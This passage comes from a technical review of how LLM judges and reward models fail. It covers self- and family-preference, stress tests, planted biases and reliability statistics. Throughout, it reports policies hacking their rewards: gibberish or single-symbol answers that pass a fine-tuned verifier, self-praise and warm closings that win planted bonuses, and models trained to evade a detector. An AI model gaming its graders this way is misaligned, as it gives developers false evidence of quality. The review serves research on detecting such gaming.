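| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. But some large effects remained. On MMLU, self-preference rose steadily with size among the five Qwen2.5 models, although the result for the largest is based on only 50 questions. GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's poor summary than its own.

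Whether a judge favours its own work or simply misses the error matters for understanding judges, but less for training a policy. If a judge gives its own wrong answers a 65% chance of winning, a policy that makes similar mistakes will often earn reward for them in either case. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The control therefore lowers the estimate of self-preference without making the judge more accurate.

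### Judges and their relatives

A developer who avoids having a model grade itself may still use a judge from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families judge pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own output. A simple way to measure favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. But this makes a judge from the strongest family look biased even if it is fair. The researchers therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

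family preference = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

A family's support is its share of the wins, counting each tie as half a win. The table gives both measures. The simple measure follows from the support figures because each judge's support must average 50% across the four families.

| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Simple measure | Corrected measure |
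|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 points | 7.6 points |

Qwen's and Yi's judges show the same preference for their own family under the corrected measure, although the simple measure makes Qwen's look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Familiar wording may explain much of it, because the judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, token for token. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

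The size of the preference may be different in current judges. The judges tested date from 2024, and they chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these pairs as ties, which may have hidden some real favouritism.

The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found a larger effect. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than judges from other families did. One of the two was the judge's own answer, so this figure mixes self-preference with family preference.

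Other studies suggest that the effect varies between families. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports family preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tests judges that read images as well as text. It finds that the judge favored the related model in 9 of the 12 pairings among four Qwen-based models. If each pairing were a fair coin toss, nine or more would show this preference about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a family-wide pattern is modest.

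Even a small family preference can affect rankings. Awuni and colleagues found an average effect of 6.7 points, which they compared with the typical gap of about 1.1 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard. In their own data, changing the mix of families on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

*CoEval* (2026) describes a simple safeguard: dropping every judge that comes from the same company as the model being graded. This keeps family preference out of the scores, but different panels then grade different models. If one company's judge is unusually strict, it lowers the scores of every model except that company's own. A developer can correct for this by measuring how strict each judge is on a common set of answers. The safeguard doesn't correct mistakes that judges from different companies share.

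## Testing a grader while a model trains against it

Most stress tests use a fixed set of answers, but training changes what the policy writes. After a few hundred steps, the grader may be scoring text that was rare or absent in those tests.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 answers from an untrained policy is of a kind that the grader wrongly gives full marks. A test with 500 answers has about a 61% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains one, a single error in 500 still looks excellent. Training can then make these answers common. Developers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its original behaviour. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty satisfies

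new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the extra reward that the faulty answers earn over all the others. With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, their share rises from 0.1% to 13%. With β = 0.05, it rises to 96%. The grader is exactly the same as before, but it is now wrong about nearly everything it reads. Real training gets there only if the policy produces such answers often enough to learn from them, so some gaps stay unexploited.

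Something like this probably happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where wrong credit grew as training went on, and in Tiwari and colleagues' work, where the policy learned to raise its scores from a process reward model through style. A developer can look for it by saving copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals and testing the grader on fresh answers from each one.

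### A better verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several verifiers. Most were hybrids, in which a rule-based program checked each answer first and a language model rechecked only the answers the program rejected. With the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second checker, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone.

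The researchers then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers more accurately. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Its recall (the share of right answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Given these figures, a developer would have switched to the new verifier.

The reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged after about 450 training iterations. To check whether the policy had really improved, the researchers sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers. GPT-4o's scores stayed close to the training reward until the surge, then fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text instead of an answer.

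Ordinary models rarely write answers like that, so an ordinary test set wouldn't include them. The researchers therefore built another fixed test from 471 problems and 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows how often three of the model-based verifiers accepted some of these answers.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
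| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | no |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | no |

This test would have flagged the fine-tuned verifier. It would not have flagged xVerify-3B, which returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and whose rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's scores throughout training. But it would have flagged the original small model, which accepted gibberish twice as often as the fine-tuned version and yet was not exploited during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned version. Chance may also have mattered, since a policy has to happen to produce a worthless answer before it can learn to repeat it.

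Larger models resisted these attacks better but were still vulnerable. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the worthless answers on average, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a maths-specialised model of the same size, accepted 12.0%.

Another way to reduce the risk is to leave less for a language model to decide. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier from Meta for AI agents that carry out tasks on a simulated phone. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list written by human annotators. Details such as identifiers must match exactly, and a language model judges only flexible text, with extra checks against attempts to trick it. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of the runs this verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a language model judging alone. These figures come from a fixed set of runs, so they have the same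 limitation as the accuracy figures for the mathematics verifiers, but exact matching does give a policy fewer opportunities to fool the verifier with persuasive text.

### Repeating the edits at every checkpoint

GPT-4o was a useful check on the mathematics policy because each problem had a known answer. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, and the tricks that fool the training judge may also fool a stronger one. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) instead proposes editing the policy's answers at every checkpoint. If a policy's high scores come from headings and bullet points, removing that formatting should lower the scores.

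Their Evaluator Stress Test works as follows:

1. A program makes five versions of an answer with a different format, for example with paragraphs in place of bullets. The content stays the same and the length stays within 5%.
2. It makes five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information.
3. Automatic checks reject versions that have changed the meaning.
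4. The judge scores the remaining versions. The *format drop* is the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and the *content drop* is the same calculation for the other versions.

The test then computes

G = format drop ÷ (format drop + content drop + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the answer owes its score to its format. The test flags an answer when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold that the researchers chose because it gave the best results on validation cases.

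The checks on meaning are stricter than those in many paraphrase tests. The edited text must have a cosine similarity above 0.85 to the original, and a model trained to recognise logical implication must assign a probability above 0.7 to each text implying the other. Summaries must also keep more than 80% of their key names and other entities. About 94% of the format edits and 92% of the content edits passed. People compared a sample of 100 edits of each type with the originals and accepted 87% as equivalent. The false-alarm rate was 6.2% with edits that passed the checks, compared with 18.3% with format edits that failed.

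However, a paraphrase that passes these checks has the same content as before, while Akter and colleagues define content sensitivity as the change in score when the quality of the content changes. Both kinds of edit therefore preserve meaning, so a perfectly invariant judge would give all ten versions the original score, and G would be zero whether the answer was excellent or terrible. In practice, G compares how much a judge's score changes with format and how much it changes with wording. The content edits would show whether an answer's substance earned its score only if they damaged that substance, for example by deleting the kidney warning from an answer about a drug.

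### Two worked cases

The researchers give one example of a legitimate improvement and one of a gamed answer. They don't report G for either, but it can be calculated from the figures in the table. The judge and the human raters scored the answers out of 10.

| Answer | Judge's score | Human score | Format drop | Content drop | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
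| Repetitive text with many bullets and headings | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

For the summary, G is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.15), or about 0.35, safely below the threshold. For the repetitive text, G is 0.31/(0.31 − 0.12), or about 1.63, so the test correctly flags it. This value is above 1 because the content edits raised the score, which made the content drop negative. Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither drop is negative.

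The formula becomes erratic in such cases. A content drop of −0.30 would give a G of about 31, while a drop of −0.32 would give about −31 and raise no alarm, although the two answers would be almost identical. Subtracting the content drop from the format drop would avoid this, because the result would change by only 0.02.

The researchers' main example from training also has a sign problem. They report that converting paragraphs to bullets and adding headers raised the scores of a policy's summaries by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. They interpret this as format exploitation, but the increase means the policy had not yet taken full advantage of the judge's preference for this formatting. By the paper's definition, the format drop is −0.23 and the content drop is 0.08, so G is −0.23/(−0.23 + 0.08), or about 1.53, and the test would wrongly raise an alarm.

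Akter and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. If G exceeds the threshold τ, they argue, the judge's score must on average exceed the human score by at least

τ/(1 − τ) × content drop − δ

where δ, at most 0.15, allows for edits that slightly changed the quality. The full version subtracts a further amount for mistakes in the meaning checks, which can only weaken the guarantee. With τ = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.5. Using the largest value of δ, the repetitive text gives

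1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15 = −0.33

The guarantee is therefore only that the judge's score is at most 0.33 below the human score. That could hold even if people rated the answer somewhat higher than the judge did, so it doesn't show that the judge overrated the answer. The same is true of every answer with a negative content drop, including the paper's example of gaming. When δ is 0.15, the content drop must exceed 0.10 before the guarantee implies that the judge scored the answer higher than people did.

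The proof also omits a term, the difference between the judge's score and the human score for the reformatted answer. Suppose the judge and human raters both give an answer 0.7. The judge gives the reformatted versions 0.4 and the paraphrased versions 0.55, while people still give all of them 0.7. The format drop is 0.30, the content drop is 0.15, and G is about 0.67. The edits did not change the quality, so δ is zero, and the formula implies that the judge overrates the original by at least 0.225. But the judge gives the original the same score as people do, and underrates only the edited versions.

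### How well the alarm works

The stress test is one of three detectors in the full system. The second tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and raises an alarm when it falls unusually far. The third looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. The system uses the first five checkpoints of a training run for calibration and raises no alarms during them. From the sixth onwards, either a fall in correlation or a high G can trigger an alarm.

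Akter and colleagues tested the system on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and answering long questions with citations. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters using two methods, with GPT-4 or Llama-3-70B as the judge. Three people labelled each of 1,200 pairs of responses. The gaming rate ranged from 15.9% to 21.3%, depending on the task and the judge.

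The headline results are a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that people also called gaming) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gaming cases that the system flagged). The overall gaming rate was 17.1%, or about 205 of the 1,200 cases. At that precision and recall, the system would catch about 161 of the 205, miss 44 and raise 56 false alarms.

Those rates are probably a little too high. They are identical to the results for summaries judged by GPT-4, which have an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.763, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the paper's main table. Elsewhere the paper gives an overall precision of 71.7%, a recall of 75.2% and an F1 of 0.734. These lower figures are more believable because the average F1 of the eight combinations is 0.737.

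The researchers report recall of 75.2% at a threshold of 0.5 and 78.6% at a threshold of 0.6. These figures also can't both be right for the same cases, because raising a threshold can only remove flags, which can't increase recall.

The evidence for an early warning is weak. Akter and colleagues report that the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline, which the paper defines as the policy winning less than half of human comparisons. This lead comes from the detector that tracks correlation with human scores, not from the edits. In the detailed example, that detector raised its alarm at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and at checkpoint 3 with Llama-3-70B, both during the calibration phase, when the system isn't supposed to raise alarms.

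The researchers also state that the system needs no new human labels after calibration, but measuring a correlation with human scores at checkpoint 8 requires human scores from that checkpoint. A team that collects those can compare them with the judge's scores directly. If the 1,200 labelled pairs were spread evenly across 32 combinations of settings with ten checkpoints each, there would also be only about four pairs per checkpoint in each combination, far too few to measure a correlation.

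The edits seem to improve detection. Removing the stress test from the system lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, a larger loss than removing either of the other detectors. A simple baseline that used only features such as bullets and headings had an F1 of 0.565. F1 fell only to 0.709 when the stress test used three kinds of edit, such as reordering sentences, that the researchers had not used to set the threshold.

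On its own, however, the stress test caught 76% of gaming that depended on format but only 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations. An invented citation stays in the answer with or without bullets, so the judge rewards every version equally. Tracking the correlation with human scores caught 67% to 71% of these cases. When the researchers trained models to evade the stress test using a description of how it works, its precision fell to 65.9% and its recall to 68.7%.

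Acting on the alarms improved the policies. The researchers lowered the scores of flagged answers by 20%, switched judges at random or removed flagged examples from training. The policy's win rate in human comparisons rose from 52.1% to 60.4%, while the same amount of extra computing without a detector raised it only to 54.2%. It is less clear which step caused the improvement. In one table, the 20% penalty alone gives the full 60.4%, but in another, the penalty and data filtering without judge switching give only 57.6%.

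The paper's other headline result provides no evidence for the stress test, although Akter and colleagues present it as a result of that test. It is a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for agents trained in video games, simulated robotics and similar environments. The same figures appear in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), which attributes them to six detectors that monitor training for problems. One detects unusual sequences of actions, for example, and another detects impossibly high scores. None of the six changes a feature of the environment to see whether the reward persists. The 2026 paper describes the same six detectors in its appendix.

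Repeating the edits at every checkpoint is still a sensible idea, and the researchers estimate that it adds only about 2% to training time. But the published results don't show how early or how reliably it detects gaming, and the experiment used old judge models.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Part of the difficulty in testing an alarm is that nobody knows exactly when a policy began to exploit its grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a known flaw to the grader themselves. In their system, called CHERRL, the policy's reward is

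reward = score from an ordinary judge + 0.5 × bonus

A separate judge sets the bonus to 1 if an answer has a particular feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features are certain words, a fixed three-part format, a warm closing phrase, and praise of the answer itself. The policy receives only the total of the bonus and the ordinary score, but the researchers see each separately, so they can watch the bonus grow while the ordinary score stalls or falls.

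They trained Qwen3-4B on two task sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with one planted bias in each run. Qwen3.5-27B acted as both judges. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where the average bonus was clearly above zero and many of the highest-scoring answers had the rewarded feature. The exact step depends on the cut-offs for these two conditions, so they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result. The table gives that step, with the full range in brackets.

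| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | certain words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| VerInstruct | warm closing | not given | not during the run |
| HealthBench | warm closing | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | certain words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
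| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| HealthBench | format | not given | not during the run |

The policy exploited six of the eight biases, and the time it took varied by a factor of seven. The odds ratio helps explain the differences. It compares the odds that a good answer has the rewarded feature with the odds that a poor answer has it, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally likely in both. A ratio of 0.53 means it is less common in good answers, so training toward good answers discourages it.

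Within each set of tasks, the policy exploited biases with higher ratios sooner. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, so developers could check these ratios before training. A bias towards a feature that good answers often have may be more urgent to fix. The researchers suspect that the two unexploited biases reward features too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover in the time available.

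Once hacking began, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. The format was harder for the policy to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. A larger bonus didn't make the format spread much faster, which suggests that the policy's ability was the main limit. A more capable policy might have exploited the same bias faster.

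These dates show that a clean result at one checkpoint is weak evidence about later ones. In the self-praise runs, a developer could have tested the policy at step 400, found nothing, and been badly wrong to assume the same at step 500.

### What the planted biases did to the policies

The researchers compared each hacked policy with one trained on the ordinary judge alone, without a planted bias. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the policy trained on the ordinary judge scored 33.3. The three hacked VerInstruct policies scored 23.7 to 27.3, worse than before training.

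The results on HealthBench were more mixed. The untrained model scored 42.8, and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policy that exploited self-praise scored only 36.1, but those that exploited certain words and warm closings scored 44.4 and 43.2. These two improved on the untrained model while exploiting the bias, but by less than the policy trained without one.

An outside benchmark can miss such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general prompts, the VerInstruct policy that praised itself scored 10.5, while the untrained model scored 10.3 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. A developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the policy that followed instructions worst of the four. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's judge may share the preferences that the policies had learned to exploit.

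CHERRL's "clean" score has a similar limitation, because it comes from a language model with its own biases. "Clean" means only that nobody added a bonus to the score. The planted biases are also simpler than most real ones. Each run has only one, which gives a large bonus for a feature that is easy to see. Real judges have many overlapping preferences, and a policy can exploit several of them a little at a time.

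### Finding the start of hacking in a training log

Wang and colleagues used the six hacked runs to test a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA). It is a language model with tools for reading a training log and running calculations on it. The log contains the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the bonus or any hint about the planted bias. The agent compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what has changed, and narrows down the step where the change began.

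For comparison, the researchers gave the same logs to Claude Code, a general programming agent, with four models. They also tested a simple monitor that read three answers, with their reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. The table shows the average distance between each detector's estimate and the reference step, counting only the runs in which that detector raised an alarm.

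| Detector | Model | Runs detected | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA | Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| RHDA | Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 steps |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 steps |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 steps |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 steps |
| Simple monitor | Qwen3.5-plus | 3 of 6 | 72 steps |

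RHDA did best. Most of its error came from the format run, where hacking developed so gradually that RHDA's estimate of step 383 was still inside the reference range. Much of the error with Claude Opus also came from that run, where it placed the start of hacking 180 steps too early. Letting the simple monitor see the scores did not help. It still missed three runs, which suggests that comparing early and late answers matters more than seeing the reward. For example, a warm closing phrase looks harmless until it appears in nearly every answer.

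The agent had the complete log, including the late steps where the hacking was obvious, so the test shows that it can date hacking after the fact but not that it can give an early warning. RHDA cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to run it at every checkpoint during training, but it might be less accurate with only the log up to that point.

All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't provide a false-alarm rate either. A detector that flagged every run would have scored six out of six. Policies also change their style during healthy training, and a developer who stopped a run for every new habit would lose a lot of useful training. The obvious controls are policies trained on the ordinary judge alone and the two runs in which the policy didn't exploit the planted bias.

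The agent was also better at identifying when the hacking began than at explaining it. On HealthBench, the version with Qwen3.5-397B identified the start of self-praise to within one step but described the problem as a formatting template. It described the warm closings as excessive length. A developer who acted on those descriptions would have penalised templates and long answers, while the judge kept rewarding self-praise and warm closings.

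## Counting failures and checking the test itself

The failure rates in these studies range from under 1% to more than 90%, but averaging them would be meaningless because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues counted reward models when they found that eight of ten scored below chance, but they counted pairs of answers when they reported each model's accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria before training, while the exploitation rate, which covers only newly credited criteria, reached 65%. Wang and colleagues counted training runs, and a policy exploited six of their eight planted biases. Counting whole training environments is coarser still, because a single exploit marks an environment as failed.

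### One judge, six failure rates

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate several failure rates for the same judge. The test used 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them, so Zhu knew every correct verdict in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide which statements each answer contained. It returned readable verdicts for 180 answers, and 85 of those 1,800 verdicts were wrong.

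| What the rate counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All readable verdicts | 4.7% |
| Verdicts on statements missing from the answer | 10.4% |
| Verdicts on statements present in the answer | 0.1% |
| Pass-or-fail decisions, with five statements needed to pass | 7.2% |
| Checklist lines with at least one error | 26% |
| All verdicts, counting unreadable ones as errors | 18.3% |

The 10.4% matters most for training, because a policy gains unearned reward only when the judge credits something that isn't there. Five of the checklist's 130 lines account for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer who wants to repair the checklist should look at individual lines.

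### The worst of many attempts

Some studies try several variants of each case and count a failure if any of them changes the verdict. If each variant independently flips a verdict with probability p, the chance of at least one flip in k variants is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each variant independently flips the verdict in 5% of cases, the share of cases with at least one flip is 23% for five variants, 40% for ten, and 76% for 28, the number of changes in reWordBench, even though the judge is equally stable in all three tests. In practice the flips are rarely independent, because some cases are close calls. With ten variants, the share could be anywhere from 5%, if every variant flips the same cases, to 50%, if each flips different ones.

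Quoting the extremes of many runs has a similar effect. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had three LLM judges choose the best of five answers to difficult reasoning questions, and repeated this 100 times with different random seeds. They emphasise that agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1, but half of the runs fell within a much narrower range, between 0.395 and 0.469.

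A worst-of-many rate is still useful when someone can choose the worst case, as a developer could by picking the prompt that favours its own model. The rate needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Subasic and colleagues, for example, compared five wordings of a prompt with five runs of one wording.

### What a test with no failures shows

If a test finds no failures in n independent cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is

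1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent test cases produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n when n is large. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Cases, with no failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The number of relevant cases can be much smaller than the number of tests. Qin and colleagues swapped the judge in 60 tests and no exploit verdict changed, but only ten of those verdicts could have changed. The upper bound on the rate of change is therefore 26%, rather than the 5% or so that 60 relevant cases would give. A developer who wants to rule out a fault that appears in one answer in 1,000 needs about 3,000 relevant answers without a failure.

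Related cases also provide less information than independent ones. Zhu's 1,800 verdicts came from only 13 questions, and answers to the same question shared a checklist. Treating the verdicts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 5.7% for the error rate. Zhu resampled whole questions instead and got an interval of 2.6% to 6.9%, which is more than twice as wide.

### Invariance and sensitivity by judge

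Chen and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.319 across their seven judges, but the judges differed widely. They measured sensitivity on 246 meaning-changing edits and invariance on 96 meaning-preserving ones. The judges graded each claim on a scale, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off to keep invariance at or above 0.90.

The table shows sensitivity by type of edit. *Scope* edits make a claim cover more, for example by changing "some" to "all", and *strength* edits make it more certain, for example by removing "may". The last column shows how often a judge gave exactly the same grade when it graded the same text again.

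| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Scope edits | Strength edits | Same grade on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
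| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |

All seven judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was negligible. The averages were 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, so a test's measured sensitivity depends on its mix of edits. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of edit, since judges noticed a deleted condition (a strength edit) 38% of the time but a wider population (a scope edit) only 30% of the time.

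The ranking of the judges is less certain than it appears in the table. GLM 4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, so the researchers could not set every judge to the same invariance. GLM 4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout both had an invariance of 0.979, and a looser cut-off might have made them more sensitive. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its grade when the grading was repeated, but its verdict changed after only 8% of the harmless edits, so random variation can't explain much of its 56% sensitivity.

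Chen and colleagues also write in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions. They later list the experiment for this as not yet run, so the claim is only a prediction.

Chen and colleagues go too far in claiming that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously measured sensitivity in judges. The Judge Reliability Harness, released in March 2026, five months before their paper, already included edits that reverse the correct verdict, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* also notes. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind on judges that read images, and narrow their claim to measuring sensitivity and invariance together, on text, with people deciding what each edit changed. Even the narrower claim needs some qualification, because the harness used both kinds of edit on text and let people review them. But Dev and colleagues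 compared verdicts with expected labels and did not hold invariance fixed, so the comparison in the table seems to add something new.

### Labels that a crude classifier can predict

Agreement with a benchmark's labels is good evidence about a judge only if the labels are hard to predict without assessing quality. Chen and colleagues checked this with simple classifiers that see only superficial features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Guessing would match 50% of the labels on pairs of answers. The best classifier matched 54.7% on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The researchers say this range of 55% to 67% covers five public sets, but it covers only these four. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, not pairs.

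RewardBench limited the length of the better answers to prevent a preference for long ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench includes every answer in three styles, which probably explains why its labels were the hardest to predict.

These scores are a useful minimum for a judge to beat. A judge that agrees with 67% of the MT-Bench votes has done no better than a classifier that can't follow an argument. To reach 85%, it must be using something the classifier doesn't. The scores don't show that the labels are wrong, since voters may sincerely prefer longer answers. The classifiers also had some access to content, because strings of up to five characters include whole short words.

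### Separating wording from chance

Lukassen and colleagues subtracted the flip rate on identical input, which gives a fair estimate of how many flips a rewording adds. However, repeating a single prompt doesn't show how the judge would respond to other wordings. In a pilot with 20 answers, Zhu ran the same judge twice and got identical scores. A reliability coefficient based on those runs would be 1 even if most of the verdicts were wrong.

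Zhu therefore proposes a *crossed design*, in which the judge scores all 210 answers under each of three phrasings of the instructions, with the checklist unchanged. The variance in the scores then has three parts: differences between answers, differences between phrasings, and a remainder. The reliability of a score from one phrasing is

Φ = answer variance ÷ (answer variance + phrasing variance + remainder)

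If these are 0.99, 0.04 and 0.09, Φ is about 0.88. Zhu has tested the design only in simulations, which suggest that three phrasings are too few. When the true phrasing variance was about 0.18, estimates of it had a standard deviation of 0.183, about as large as the variance itself. For p phrasings, the relative error is roughly √(2/(p − 1)), so using nine phrasings instead of three would halve it.

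The remainder also combines random variation with a more important effect, which is that changing the phrasing can change which answer wins. Suppose two answers score 3 and 4 under one phrasing. A second phrasing that scores them 4 and 5 is more generous but keeps their order, while a third that scores them 5 and 4 reverses it. The design counts part of this reversal as remainder, where it can't be distinguished from random variation. Scoring every combination of answer and phrasing at least twice would separate the two.

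Another weakness of reliability coefficients is that they depend on the answers in the test. A common one, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct labels, so KR-20 could not be used to tell this judge from one that never errs. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Calculating the same coefficient from correct labels shows how much of its value comes from the test set.

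### An item-response model

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapted a statistical model that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The answer takes the place of the student and each phrasing of the judge's prompt takes the place of a question. For an answer of quality θ,

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

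Here α measures how sharply a phrasing separates good answers from bad ones, and β_k is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring k or more. Each phrasing has its own α and β_k, but the answer's quality, θ, stays the same. For example, with α = 2 and β_4 = 0.5, an answer of quality 1 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym raises β_4 to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the answer hasn't changed.

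The researchers tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025 with the original prompt and three light edits: typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They set one standard for consistency across phrasings and another for reliability, the share of variance in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers. No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on 6 of 20 criteria, and Qwen3-30B met both on none.

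A low reliability figure may not be due to the judge. Choi and colleagues take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but Zhu objects that the value also depends on how much the answers vary. The results support this objection. Six of the seven judges had their lowest reliability, 0.34 to 0.53, when rating whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, perhaps because almost all the replies were understandable and so varied little.

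The experiment also ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random variation. A judge's grades can still vary a lot at that setting, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did, so some of the apparent effects of wording may be due to chance. The model also can't be used to detect mistakes the judge makes consistently, because it estimates an answer's quality from the judge's own scores.

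### Giving the judge two identical answers

A judge that compares two answers should declare a tie when they are identical. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* calls any preference between exact duplicates "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Testing the judge on ordinary pairs as well as duplicates shows whether it avoids false preferences by declaring too many ties.

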